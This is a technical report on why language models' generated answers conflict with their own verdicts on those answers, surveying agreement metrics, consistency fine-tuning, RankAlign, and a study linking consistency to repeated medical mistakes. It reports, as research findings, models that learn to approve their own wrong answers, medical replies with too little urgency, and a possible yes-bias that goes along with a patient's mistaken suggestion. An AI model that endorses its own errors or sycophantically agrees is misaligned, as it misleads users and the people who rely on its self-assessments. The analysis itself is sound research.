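# Inconsistency between what language models generate and how they judge it

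## Asking a language model for an answer and for a verdict

People can ask a language model a question and take its answer, or show it an answer and ask whether that answer is right. The model's responses should agree, but they often conflict. In September 2023, OpenAI's ChatGPT answered "15" to "what is 7+8?" and then answered "False" to "7+8=15, True or False". *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) opens with that exchange and counts such conflicts. GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, contradicted itself in about a quarter of the paper's cases.

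Newer models still have this problem. In *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe frontier models that give a response high probability and then judge it incorrect, or give it low probability and then judge it correct. This matters because developers use a model's judgments to improve its answers. They have the model review its own draft, pick the best of several answers, or grade the answers that will become its next training data. These methods help only if judging an answer brings in information that the model missed when generating it.

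This report calls a language model the *generator* when it produces an answer and the *validator* when it judges answers. The validator returns a *verdict*, which can be yes or no, a score, or a choice between candidates. Other authors call the validator a verifier, evaluator or discriminator. A *candidate answer* is any answer given to the validator to judge, whether or not the model wrote it.

### From token probabilities to answers and verdicts

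A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write an answer, it picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the question and on the tokens before it. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers usually take logarithms and add:

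log P(answer | question) = log P(token 1 | question) + log P(token 2 | question, token 1) + …

Every term in that sum is zero or negative, so extra tokens can lower the total but never raise it. A long correct answer can therefore score below a short wrong one. For comparison, *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) also uses a version of the score that averages over the answer's length.

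*Greedy decoding* picks the most probable next token at every step. Sampling draws the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities, and a setting called *temperature* controls how often less probable tokens come up. At temperature 1 the model's own probabilities apply, and as the temperature falls towards zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, which does not always produce the most probable answer. Suppose a wrong first token has probability 0.6 and the right first token has 0.4. The wrong token has two equally likely continuations, so each of those wrong answers has probability 0.3. The right token has only one continuation, so the right answer has probability 0.4. Greedy decoding produces a wrong answer, although the right one is the most probable of the three. Partly for this reason, Gekhman and colleagues do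 not infer what a model knows from any single output, and collect one greedy answer and 1,000 samples at temperature 1 for each question.

A model produces a verdict the same way it produces an answer. The prompt contains the question, a candidate answer and a request for a judgment, and the researcher compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had models propose an answer and then recorded P(True), the probability the model gives to that answer being correct. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, divided the probability of "yes" by the total for "yes" and "no", which excludes other possible tokens. Rodriguez and colleagues use the *log-odds*, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". It is 0 at an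 even split and about 2.2 when "yes" has 90%.

Nothing here shows the validator who wrote the answer. Kadavath and colleagues note that in their set-up a model cannot distinguish tokens it wrote from tokens supplied by someone else. They also find that models tend to rate their own samples as more plausible, which makes judging their own answers harder than judging answers from other sources.

### Agreement, accuracy gap and selection gain

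The "gap" between generating and verifying covers at least three quantities that can change independently, although papers in this area describe it as a single gap.

*Agreement* is how often the validator endorses the generator's answers. The *accuracy gap* is the model's accuracy as validator minus its accuracy as generator. *Selection gain* is how much the average quality of the answers rises when the model's own verdicts are used to filter or reweight them.

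Suppose a model gets 40% of its sampled answers right, and consider three validators that might judge them. The figures are hypothetical.

| Validator | Agreement | Accuracy gap | Selection gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones | 50% | +34 points | +24 points |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects everything | 0% | +20 points | undefined, since no answers remain |

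Only the validator in the top row is useful, and its agreement is middling. Approving every answer gives perfect agreement without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, a problem that Li and colleagues noticed and designed their benchmark to prevent. Rejecting every answer gives a respectable accuracy gap only because most of the answers are wrong.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, offer a correction for that last problem. Let α be the share of candidates that are wrong. The validator's accuracy is then

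(1 − α) × P(accept a right answer) + α × P(reject a wrong answer),

and they subtract from it the larger of α and 1 − α, which is the score of a validator that always returns the commoner verdict. In the table α is 0.6, so the top validator's 74% accuracy shrinks to 14 points of real skill. If only one candidate in ten were wrong, a validator would have to beat 90% before it counted as useful. The choice of wrong candidates matters as well: as Davidson and colleagues point out, a model will turn down "Banana" as the French capital far more readily than it will turn down "London".

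*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definition of selection gain. It is the average quality of the model's answers after their distribution is reweighted by the validator's scores, minus the average quality before. The reweighting can be all-or-nothing, as in *rejection sampling*, which discards answers that score below a threshold. Selection gain depends on the variety of the generator's answers in a way that the accuracy gap does not. Under greedy decoding, every attempt at a question produces the same answer, so even a perfect validator has no better one to select.

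Papers on this subject use "gap" for different quantities, so their figures are not directly comparable. Song and colleagues use "generation-verification gap" for a quantity that is large when the verdicts help a lot. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, use the same term for something close to the opposite. They take the chance that at least one of K sampled answers is correct and subtract the chance that the selected answer is correct, so their gap is large when correct answers are often sampled but not selected. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) defines the gap as the difference between the model's capability as a solver and as a verifier. The older "generator-discriminator gap" of Saunders and colleagues is closer to selection gain,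 since they let the validator pick the better of two answers and compare the result with an average one.

The accuracy gap is frequently positive, which fits the common assumption that checking is easier than doing. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check, step by step, their own solutions to very hard mathematics problems, and each model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. Approving every step would only have made the two shares equal. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written problems, and found that as models improved, their accuracy at judging other models' answers rose faster than their accuracy at answering. That result is harder to interpret, because when nearly all the candidate answers are wrong, a validator can score well by rejecting them all.

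Language models can also be better at generating answers than at judging them. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) says the recurring finding is that verification is easier than generation, but it cites an exception from software testing. Language models were better at writing test oracles, which specify a test's correct result, than at classifying which oracles were correct. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) argues that models trained directly to reproduce expert-like outputs acquire an ability to generate that does not depend on understanding and so can exceed it.

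### Facts, problems and taste

Whether checking is easier than doing depends on what the task is. Davidson and colleagues divide tasks into factual, computational and aesthetic.

For facts, asking for an answer tests recall ("What is the capital of France?"), while asking for a verdict tests recognition ("Is Paris the capital of France?"). Davidson and colleagues suggest that the form of the output widens the difference between the two in language models, because a model chooses a verdict from a couple of tokens but generates an answer as a sequence, drawing each token from the full vocabulary.

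Song and colleagues expected no such advantage because, in their view, a model either saw the fact in training or did not, and checking its answer adds little. Their trivia results were consistent with this. The largest Qwen-2 model they tested answered 41% of the questions correctly, and filtering its answers by its own verdicts changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Davidson and colleagues, who trained models on invented facts, did find a gap between generating and judging facts, but only at certain levels of exposure to them in training. The two groups may disagree partly because one reports selection gain and the other compares accuracies.

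Computational tasks are used to compare solving a problem with checking a solution. The intuition that checking is easier comes from the P versus NP question, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Computer scientists have long expected the answer to be no. Davidson and colleagues go further and write that solving is "provably harder" for many problems. This overstates the classic results they cite, which show that either all of a large family of problems can be solved quickly or none can, but leave open which is true.

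The intuition holds in some experiments. A Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once, is hard to find but easy to check. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), a small model trained to tell correct cycles from incorrect ones did so accurately but failed to generate a single correct cycle.

A task that is easy to check in principle may still be hard for a given model to check. Song and colleagues tested models on four-by-four sudoku, where checking means looking for repeated digits. The smaller Qwen-2 models gained essentially nothing from their own verdicts. The largest solved 9% of the puzzles unaided and gained 17 percentage points from its verdicts. They guess that most models' training data contains plenty of mathematics being checked but very little sudoku.

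In aesthetic tasks, the contrast is between making something good and recognizing it. Many readers can recognize great prose but can't write it. Similarly, a model can prefer a stronger model's output to its own without being able to match it. These tasks have no answer key, so "accuracy" has to mean something like agreement with human raters, and the gap between generation and judgment is hard to measure and explain.

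### Three explanations

Why would one set of trained weights give conflicting results? There are three explanations on offer, and they make different predictions.

One explanation is that answering and judging are separate abilities that training develops separately. Davidson and colleagues take this view of facts, and want researchers to treat verification and generation as "distinct capabilities with different learning dynamics". If so, the accuracy gap should depend on what the model learned in each format, and practice at answering should improve its answers but leave its verdicts roughly unchanged. The gap should also remain under ideal sampling. Even if we drew unlimited answers, merged different wordings of the same answer, and took the most probable one, the model would still get questions wrong whose answers it can judge correctly. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better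 Reasoners* (2026) reports half of this pattern. Training that improved a model's answers brought no matching improvement in its verdicts on them, but training it to verify did improve its answers, so the two abilities may not be fully separate.

One explanation is that much of the conflict is an artifact of sampling and measurement. Jacob, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *The Consensus Game*, call the two ways of asking "conceptually equivalent" and blame the conflict on noise in each. The generator's probability can be spread over several contradictory answers, and the verdict can be badly calibrated or depend on the wording of the question. Rodriguez and colleagues add that answers compete with one another for probability, while verdicts do not. In their example, "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both correct names for a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart. A good validator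 should accept both, but a generator will rarely write the second because people rarely say it, so its low probability reflects usage rather than doubt about the medicine. If artifacts are the main cause, the conflict should shrink as researchers correct the scores for such effects, decode more carefully, and word the judging question in several ways.

The third explanation is that the model has *a judgment that does not govern its output*. Gekhman and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They find that a simple classifier reading a model's internal activity ranks right answers above wrong ones better than the model's own token probabilities or its P(True) do. But the explanation holds only if three conditions are met. First, the information must be present while the model is writing. A judgment that appears only when the model is shown a candidate answer is recognition, which the separate-abilities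 account already covers. Second, the verdict must be right under every fair way of asking. Third, the output must go against that verdict. The classifier reads the question together with a candidate answer, so its result does not by itself establish the first condition.

A single conflict like the 7+8 exchange does little to show which explanation is right. The third hardly applies, since ChatGPT's output was right and its verdict was wrong. If generating and judging are separate abilities, ChatGPT had learned to complete sums better than to check them, and training it to check them should have fixed the error. But the phrasing of the question may instead have caused the "False", in which case rewording it should have been enough, without any training.

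More than one explanation can apply to the same model. It might recognize some facts that it cannot recall, miss others because greedy decoding took a wrong first token, and write a few wrong answers even though it contains usable information that they are wrong. Experiments that remove artifacts, by rescoring, resampling and rewording, take the least work, so it makes sense to run them first. Only the conflict between answers and verdicts that remains afterward can count as evidence for either of the other two explanations.

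## Checking a model's answers against its own verdicts

The simplest way to measure agreement is to have a model answer a question, show it the answer, and count how often it approves. Li and colleagues start from this idea and break it into four steps:

1. A template turns an input into a generator query, such as a request to rewrite a sentence so that it is funnier.
2. The model answers.
3. A second template puts the answer into a validator query, which asks whether the rewrite is funnier than the original.
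4. The same model returns a verdict.

The pair counts as consistent if the verdict is yes. A validator that always said yes would then get a perfect score, so Li and colleagues vary which verdict counts as consistent.

For some tasks, a random draw determines whether the generator query prompts the model for a right answer or a wrong one, such as a funnier rewrite or a less funny one. The validator should accept the funnier rewrite and reject the less funny one, so a validator that accepts every answer scores only 50%.

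For other tasks, the validator sees two texts, A and B, in random order and has to choose between them, so always choosing A also scores 50%. In question answering, the model first writes one correct answer and one misleading answer, and the validator has to pick the one the model offered as correct.

Neither change requires an answer key, so the test is easy to run on any task. However, a model that gives a wrong answer and then judges it correct still counts as consistent.

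### Scores from June 2023

Li and colleagues ran the test in June 2023 on six tasks, each with a chance score of 50%. The models are long out of date, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

| Task | What the generator has to do | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Alpaca-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Add or subtract numbers of up to five digits | 67.7% | 75.6% | 53.9% |
| Plan arithmetic | Change one number in a sum to reach a new total | 66.0% | 62.0% | 50.2% |
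| Harmful questions | Reply harmlessly to a harmful question | – | – | 51.6% |
| Prompt prioritization | Stay in an assigned persona when the task conflicts with it | 79.6% | 52.0% | 49.0% |
| Question answering | Answer trivia questions | 89.6% | 95.3% | 79.9% |
| Style transfer | Rewrite a sentence in a given style | 92.6% | 94.3% | 74.6% |
| Average | | 79.1% | 75.8% | 59.9% |

The two OpenAI models have no score for harmful questions because they gave the same stock reply to all of them. Alpaca-30B, an open model with about 30 billion parameters, was close to chance on four of the six tasks. Agreement tended to be higher on tasks where a model was more accurate.

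GPT-4's consistency scores range from 95.3% on question answering to 52.0% on prompt prioritization. In the prompt prioritization task, the model might receive the persona of a gun-control advocate and an instruction to write about the benefits of the Second Amendment, and it should stay in character. The validator then reads the text and picks which of two personas more likely wrote it. In the paper's example, the text calls the right to bear arms critical, and the validator attributes it to an advocate for the Second Amendment. The pair counts as inconsistent and lowers the score, even though the validator's verdict is sensible given that the generator dropped its persona.

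GPT-3.5 did much better on prompt prioritization because it often refused the task in a sentence that named its persona, which made validation easy. Without this task, GPT-4 would average 81.8% and GPT-3.5 79.0%, reversing their order. The task is also noisy. Li and colleagues inspected 40 of the conflicting cases by hand and found that in nine, a text could reasonably satisfy both the persona and the instruction.

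The form of the validator query matters even more. When Li and colleagues replaced the choice between two trivia answers with a true-or-false question about one answer, Alpaca-30B's agreement fell from 79.9% to 51.3%. This supports the view that much of the conflict is an artifact of measurement, and it means that an agreement score describes a model together with a particular pair of prompts. The score also depends on the few answers the model writes, so later researchers compare the generator's and validator's scores over many candidate answers.

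### When disagreement is correct

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. When asked to judge those answers, it accepts 54 of the 60 right ones and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. It accepts 66 answers in total, so agreement is 66%. Its verdicts are correct for the 54 right answers it accepts and the 28 wrong answers it rejects, so verdict accuracy is 82%.

In general, let q be the share of answers that are right, a the chance that the validator accepts a right answer, and b the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Then

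agreement = q × a + (1 − q) × b

Verdict accuracy follows the same formula with 1 − b, the chance of rejecting a wrong answer, in place of b.

When a validator accepts more answers, agreement rises, while accuracy rises if those answers are right and falls if they are wrong. A perfect validator accepts only the right answers and all of them, so its agreement equals q, the share of answers that are right, which is 60% here. That is lower than the flawed validator's 66% and far lower than the 100% of a validator that accepts everything.

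The flawed validator rejects 34 answers, 28 of which are wrong. Eliminating this model's disagreements would therefore mostly eliminate correct rejections. A good validator should often disagree with a model that makes many mistakes.

Randomly asking for wrong answers fixes part of this problem. Suppose half the queries ask for a wrong answer, the model always supplies one, and the flawed validator accepts 30% of them, the same rate as for the other wrong answers. The last column of this table gives agreement under that procedure.

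| Validator | Simple agreement | Verdict accuracy on the 100 answers | Agreement when half the queries ask for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed validator from the example | 66% | 82% | 68% |
| Perfect judge | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| Always says yes | 100% | 60% | 50% |
| Shares all the generator's mistakes | 100% | 60% | 100% |

The always-yes validator drops to chance, as intended, and the perfect judge now scores higher than the flawed one. But the perfect judge can't score above 80% until the generator improves, because it rejects the 40% of attempted right answers that are wrong. Only a validator that always agrees with the generator gets a perfect score. It accepts every answer the model offered as right, including the wrong ones, and rejects only the answers the model intended to be wrong.

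So a model can score high on a well-designed agreement test either because it answers correctly and judges those answers to be correct, or because it has the same misconceptions when it answers and when it judges.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Li and colleagues try to remove this disagreement through *consistency fine-tuning*, which doesn't require anyone to know the correct answers. (Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model.) They run the generator and validator queries on a large set of inputs and discard every pair in which the verdict conflicts with the answer. Then they train the model on the remaining pairs, raising the probability of each answer given its generator query and of each verdict given its validator query. They use the trained model to produce new pairs, more of which agree, and train the original model again on this larger set of consistent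 pairs.

This can improve accuracy because agreement works as a filter. In the invented example, 60% of all the answers are right, compared with 82% of the accepted ones (54 of 66). Li and colleagues found something similar in Alpaca-30B's arithmetic data, where keeping only the agreeing pairs raised the share of correct generator responses from 66% to 83% and the share of correct verdicts from 72% to 91%.

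Average agreement across the six tasks rose from 65.1% to 85.9% after one round, 93.0% after two and 94.1% after three. As a control, the researchers trained the same model on all the pairs without filtering, and agreement ended at 63.4%, so extra training on both formats did not raise agreement without the filter.

The starting figure of 65.1% is higher than the 59.9% in the earlier comparison of models, mostly because of prompts that have the model write out its working on the two arithmetic tasks. With these prompts, the untrained model's agreement on plan arithmetic was 71.2% instead of 50.2%. The paper's headline improvement, from 60% to 93%, compares a starting point without the prompts to an end point with them. With the prompts at both points, the gain is still large, but it is about 28 points instead of 33.

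Answers and verdicts improved too, though by less. Averaged over the paper's scores for the six tasks, generator quality rose from about 64% to 76% after one round, and validator accuracy rose from about 80% to 87%. The paper summarizes the gains as 16% for the generator and 6.3% for the validator in its abstract, but as 14% and 8.5% in the main text.

The gains were uneven. Nearly half of the generator's average improvement came from prompt prioritization, where its score rose from 42% to 78%, while its trivia score barely changed. Li and colleagues attribute this to the relative strength of the two roles. Both can improve if each catches errors that the other misses, but if one is much stronger, the agreeing pairs mostly reflect what that role can already do, and only the weaker one can learn from them.

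The training also improved agreement on material the model had not practiced on. Li and colleagues trained it on 40 writing styles and tested it on 12 others, where agreement rose from 65.9% to 87.1%. Agreement rose from 71.4% to 86.1% on a second set of factual questions, and from 75.3% to 89.9% on harmful questions about new topics.

However, the model partly just learned to agree with itself. On plan arithmetic, agreement rose from 82.4% after the first round to 97.0% after the third, while the generator's accuracy fell from 63.1% to 47.5%. On question answering, agreement was 96.4% after three rounds, but the generator's answers matched the reference answers only 67.5% of the time. If both figures cover the same mix of questions, then on at least 28.9% of them the model gave an answer that didn't match the reference and picked it again as validator. Some of those answers were probably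 correct but worded differently from the reference, but a good part of the 96.4% must still be wrong answers that the validator accepted.

The true-or-false version of question answering gives another reason for caution. Three rounds of training raised agreement to 96.4% when the validator chose between two answers, but in the true-or-false format training raised it only from 51.3% to 54.5%. Validator accuracy rose by about four points in both formats, so Li and colleagues' description of the trends as similar is fair for accuracy but not for agreement.

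Results for smaller models were weaker. Training raised agreement on arithmetic from 50.4% to 86.4% for Alpaca-7B, which has about seven billion parameters. Its validator accuracy also rose, from 53.9% to 62.3%, but its generator accuracy fell from 39.3% to 36.9%. On trivia, the generator's score fell from 62.6 to 50.4. Li and colleagues suggest that if a model starts out too inaccurate, its agreeing pairs are too poor to learn from. The arithmetic data fits this explanation, since filtering raised the accuracy of the generator's responses by only 3.4 points at 7B, compared with 17 points at 30B.

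Researchers have since trained models on their own verdicts in other ways. This early method already shows that making a model agree with itself is fairly easy, but that any gain in accuracy depends on the validator being right where the generator is wrong.

### Twelve consistency tests on newer models

High agreement need not mean that a model is reliable if the model can score well by endorsing its own mistakes. To test this, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, measured the agreement of ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and compared it with how often the models repeated known medical mistakes.

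The tests are built around concepts, meaning reusable pieces of knowledge such as Bayes' rule or myocardial infarction. A model reads a benchmark question and names the concept the question depends on. It then produces something that uses the concept and judges its own output. The questions came from five benchmarks covering general reasoning, medicine, finance and professional work, and yielded 491 concepts and 3,951 test results.

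There are twelve tests in three families:

- In two *multiple-choice* tests, the model edits a question so that a different option becomes correct, and then has to solve its own edited question. In one version it makes all the original options wrong and adds "none of the above".
- In four *rationale* tests, the model answers a question with an explanation that is sound, wrong or incomplete, depending on the instruction. It then judges whether the result fits that description.
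- In six *ontological* tests, the model lists examples, non-examples, attributes or properties of the concept, and then checks them.

These tests have different chance levels. Guessing gets 50% on a yes-or-no question but 20% on a question with five options. Mancoridis and Hitzig correct for this with the formula

corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

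The result is 0 when agreement is at chance, 1 when it is perfect, and negative when it is below chance. Observing 60% agreement gives 0.2 on a yes-or-no test and 0.5 on a five-option test, because chance agreement is 50% on the first and 20% on the second.

Scores varied widely between models, and the ranking changed from test to test. When asked to give a right answer with a wrong explanation, GPT-4o later recognized the flaw every time, for a corrected score of 1.00. GPT-5 scored −0.05, about the same as guessing. On the "none of the above" test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71 and GPT-5.2 only 0.13. The hardest test overall asked for a correct answer with incomplete reasoning. Models later judged their reasoning incomplete in only 46% of cases, slightly below chance.

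Random variation between runs explains little of this inconsistency. When Mancoridis and Hitzig repeated 200 tests five times each, on average 92% of a test's runs matched its most common result. Ignorance of the subject probably doesn't explain much of it either, since they left out multiple-choice benchmark questions that the model had initially answered wrongly. But this exclusion means that each model's score covers a somewhat different set of questions and omits the ones it finds hardest.

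### Consistency and medical mistakes

The medical mistakes come from an earlier project by Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues (2025), *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations*. They had language models play doctor and patient, and used another model to find the doctor's mistakes. They turned each mistake into a short patient message that might provoke it again, and kept the cases where GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated the mistake. Medical experts reviewed 299 of these cases and confirmed 215 as genuine mistakes in valid scenarios.

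In many of the mistakes, the model responds with too little urgency. In one case, a patient with ischemic heart disease asks whether their chest tightness is anxiety. The model replies that the symptoms fit anxiety, and adds that severe chest pain or fainting would call for emergency care. The reply is well informed, but the recorded mistake is that it puts an anxiety workup ahead of safety instructions the patient needed immediately.

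Mancoridis and Hitzig sorted the mistakes under 49 medical concepts. For each combination of model and concept, they calculated the share of mistakes that the model repeated. They then related that share to the model's corrected agreement on the concept (C) and its accuracy on standard medical exam questions about it (A):

log-odds of repeating a mistake = β₀ + β₁ × A + β₂ × C

The equation includes exam accuracy to separate the effect of consistency from that of medical knowledge. Models that did better on the exam questions repeated fewer mistakes. But the coefficient on consistency, β₂, was 1.116, so more consistent models repeated more mistakes. If a model repeats 70% of the mistakes at a consistency of 0.5, the equation predicts that it would repeat about 77% at a consistency of 0.8.

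The analysis has 440 combinations of model and concept, but they come from only about nine models, and results from the same model are likely to be similar. The appropriate p-value is therefore 0.036, which comes from two-way clustering and allows for similarity between results from the same model as well as between results on the same concept. Allowing only for similarity between results on the same concept gives a p-value below 0.000001, which makes the evidence look much stronger than it is.

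When Mancoridis and Hitzig compared each model only with itself, the link between consistency and mistakes also disappeared, with the coefficient falling to 0.147 (p = 0.66). For example, a model's unusual consistency about seizures does not help predict whether it will make more mistakes about seizures than about asthma. If consistency itself caused the mistakes, one might expect some link within models too.

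The remaining evidence is a correlation across about nine models that differ in age, developer and training. GPT-4o fits the pattern well, since it was among the most consistent models on several tests but avoided only 15% of the mistakes in the evaluation by Proniakin and colleagues. It is also the oldest OpenAI model in the group. Mistral Large avoided even fewer mistakes, 13%, but it was often inconsistent. For instance, when it had written an invalid example of a concept, it judged the example invalid only 28% of the time.

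The way Proniakin and colleagues selected the mistakes may also have helped produce the correlation. They kept only mistakes that GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated, which makes these two models look worse than they would on a neutral set. They suggest this as a reason for Gemini 2.5 Pro's low score, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is also highly consistent on several of the tests. Experts confirmed that the mistakes were real, but a language model decided whether each evaluated model had repeated them.

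The result also depends heavily on one of the twelve tests, the one on incomplete reasoning. Without it, the coefficient drops to 0.617 and p rises to 0.236. Mancoridis and Hitzig point out that this test resembles the medical failures, in which models often give sound advice but leave out a crucial warning. That resemblance makes the direction of the result stranger. A model passes the test by noticing that its reasoning is incomplete, so one would expect passing to be associated with fewer omissions in medical advice.

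### A tendency to say yes

A possible explanation is that the tests partly measure how readily a model says yes. Ten of the twelve tests end in a yes-or-no question, and in all ten the consistent verdict is yes. When the model has deliberately produced something wrong, the validator query asks whether it is wrong, so yes is still the consistent answer. A model that always said yes would get a perfect score on all ten, which is the same loophole that Li and colleagues closed in 2023.

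Correcting for chance does not stop a validator that always says yes from getting a perfect score. The formula assumes that an uninformed validator says yes half the time, so an observed consistency of 100% becomes a corrected score of 1.0. Cohen's kappa, a common alternative, estimates chance agreement from how often each side actually gives each reply. Here the consistent reply is always yes, so kappa would be zero for any model that sometimes says no and undefined for one that never does. To separate judgment from a habit of saying yes, the data must include cases where the consistent verdict is no.

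In five of the ten yes-or-no tests, yes means that the material is good, and in the other five it means that something is wrong with it. A model that approved of everything would pass five tests and fail five, so general leniency should roughly cancel out, as should general strictness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems somewhat strict. It always agreed that a list containing a false attribute was faulty, but it also rejected 61% of the lists in which it was supposed to include only true attributes. A bias toward answering yes does not cancel out, because a model that always said yes would pass all ten tests.

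The habit of answering yes could in principle link consistency to the medical mistakes. A model inclined to agree might say yes to the validator query and also go along with a patient who suggests that chest tightness is just anxiety. It would then look both consistent and unsafe, even though its consistency didn't cause the unsafe answers. This is speculation, and nobody has tested it on these data. Mancoridis and Hitzig say that further work needs to separate the tendency to respond affirmatively from consistency.

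The more consistent models may repeat more medical mistakes because their validators tend to say yes. To test this, researchers could ask the validator, at random for each output, either whether it is a valid example or whether it is an invalid one, so that the consistent answer is sometimes yes and sometimes no. If the more consistent models still repeated more medical mistakes, a habit of saying yes could not explain it. The other likely explanation is that these models make the same mistakes when generating and when judging. Testing that would require a separate check of whether their validators accept the wrong medical advice that they generate.

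## Comparing answer probabilities with verdicts over many candidate answers

An agreement test covers only the answers a model writes. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this limit with two examples from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The model's most probable completion of "Olives are a kind of" was "fruit", but it answered no when asked whether olives are fruit. An agreement test would catch that conflict. The model also accepted that poodles are mammals, yet gave "mammal" a low probability as the next word after "A poodle is a kind of". An agreement test would almost never catch this, because the model would rarely write "mammal" and so would rarely be asked to judge it.

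The missing cases matter because developers also use models to grade answers from other sources, including answers the grading model would rarely write itself.

### Scoring every candidate twice

Rodriguez and colleagues therefore take a large set of questions and candidate answers and give every candidate two scores:

generator score = log [ P(answer) / (1 − P(answer)) ]

validator score = log [ P(yes) / P(no) ]

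For the generator's score, they use only the first token of the answer, which they found informative enough for answers of one or two words. They then calculate the Pearson correlation between the two scores and multiply it by 100, so 100 means a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means no straight-line relationship.

The generator's and validator's scores can be highly correlated overall just because both are high for right answers and low for wrong ones, even if the scores are unrelated among the right answers. So Rodriguez and colleagues also calculate the correlation separately for right and wrong answers. When Gemma-2-2B had to name the category a thing belongs to, the correlation was 76.4 overall, but 54.8 among right answers and 45.1 among wrong ones.

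Correlation and agreement can also move in opposite directions. Consistency fine-tuning raised Gemma-2-2B's agreement on a synonym task from 41.5% to 93.4%, while the correlation fell from 58.4 to 55.0.

### Training the validator to follow the generator

RankAlign is a training method that makes the validator rank candidates in the same order as the generator. It draws two question-and-answer pairs at random, possibly about different questions, and keeps them if the generator's log probability for one answer is at least 2.5 higher, which makes that answer about 12 times as probable. Call the more probable pair w and the less probable one l. Leaving out a scaling constant, training then minimizes

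loss = −log σ( log P(yes | w) − log P(yes | l) )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). The loss is about 0.69 when "yes" is equally probable for both pairs, and approaches zero as "yes" becomes much more probable for w.

The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B, an open model from Meta. The last two columns give the generator's accuracy as mean reciprocal rank. A right answer scores 100 if the model ranks it first, 50 if second, 33 if third, and so on.

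| Task | Correlation before | Correlation after | Generator accuracy before | Generator accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a thing's category | 78.5 | 95.0 | 9.7 | 8.7 |
| Find a synonym in context | 53.8 | 80.0 | 23.6 | 0.2 |
| Predict the last word of a passage | 9.3 | 54.4 | 80.5 | 78.5 |
| Answer trivia questions | 13.0 | 70.0 | 47.3 | 47.6 |

Across all the models and tasks, the correlation rose by an average of 31.8 points. The improvement carried over to new words. Gemma-2-2B's correlation on the category task rose from 75.9 to 93.3 even when the training and test sets had no words in common. The improvement carried over less reliably to new tasks, and training Gemma-2-2B on trivia lowered its correlation on categories by 20.3 points.

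Some of the accuracy losses were large, although Rodriguez and colleagues describe the loss as mild. On the synonym task, the generator almost stopped ranking right answers near the top. On trivia, the share of right answers that Llama's validator accepted fell from 100% before training to 5% afterward. For the instruction-tuned version of Llama, it fell from 64.3% to zero. This can happen because subtracting the same amount from every validator score leaves the correlation unchanged, so a validator can rank candidates just as the generator does and still reject all of them.

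RankAlign would resolve the conflict in the poodle example by lowering the validator's probability that a poodle is a mammal, even though the generator may give "mammal" a low probability only because people usually call a poodle a dog. Rodriguez and colleagues also tried training the generator to follow the validator, which usually raised the correlation less than RankAlign did and lowered it for Gemma-2-2B on the synonym task. This has the opposite fault, because if the validator gives "dog" and "mammal" equal probability for a poodle, training pushes the generator to produce both equally often.

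### Correct answers that people rarely say

Rare wordings such as "myocardial infarction" compete for probability with common ones such as "heart attack". *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) shows that a correct answer in a rare wording can therefore get a lower probability than a wrong answer. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but gave "U.S. of A." a lower probability than "Canada".

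Holtzman and colleagues correct for this competition by dividing out how probable the answer is anyway:

corrected score = P(answer | question) / P(answer | neutral prompt)

The neutral prompt for "The bar closed because" is just "because". Using this score raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on one set of science questions but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on another.

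One experiment tested whether competition was to blame by reversing the questions, so that the model scored the same words, "the bar closed", after each possible cause. In the original direction, "it was 3 AM" had a log probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30 AM" about −20. In the reversed direction, "the bar closed" had a log probability of −12 after either cause. The overall results are less convincing. If competition were lowering the raw probabilities, reversing the questions should have improved accuracy, but the largest GPT-3 model scored 85.2% in the original direction and 83.6% in reverse. The reversed questions were phrased less naturally, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

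Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, calculated how much competition between wordings can affect a model's choices. If a model gives its top option a probability of 0.55 and the runner-up 0.35, only 0.10 remains for other wordings, so the choice would stand even if all of that belonged to the runner-up. When they showed instruction-tuned models the options and two worked examples, competition could have changed at most 5% of the choices. In models that benefited from seeing the options, dividing by the neutral probability generally lowered accuracy. This division also penalizes answers that are correct for many questions.

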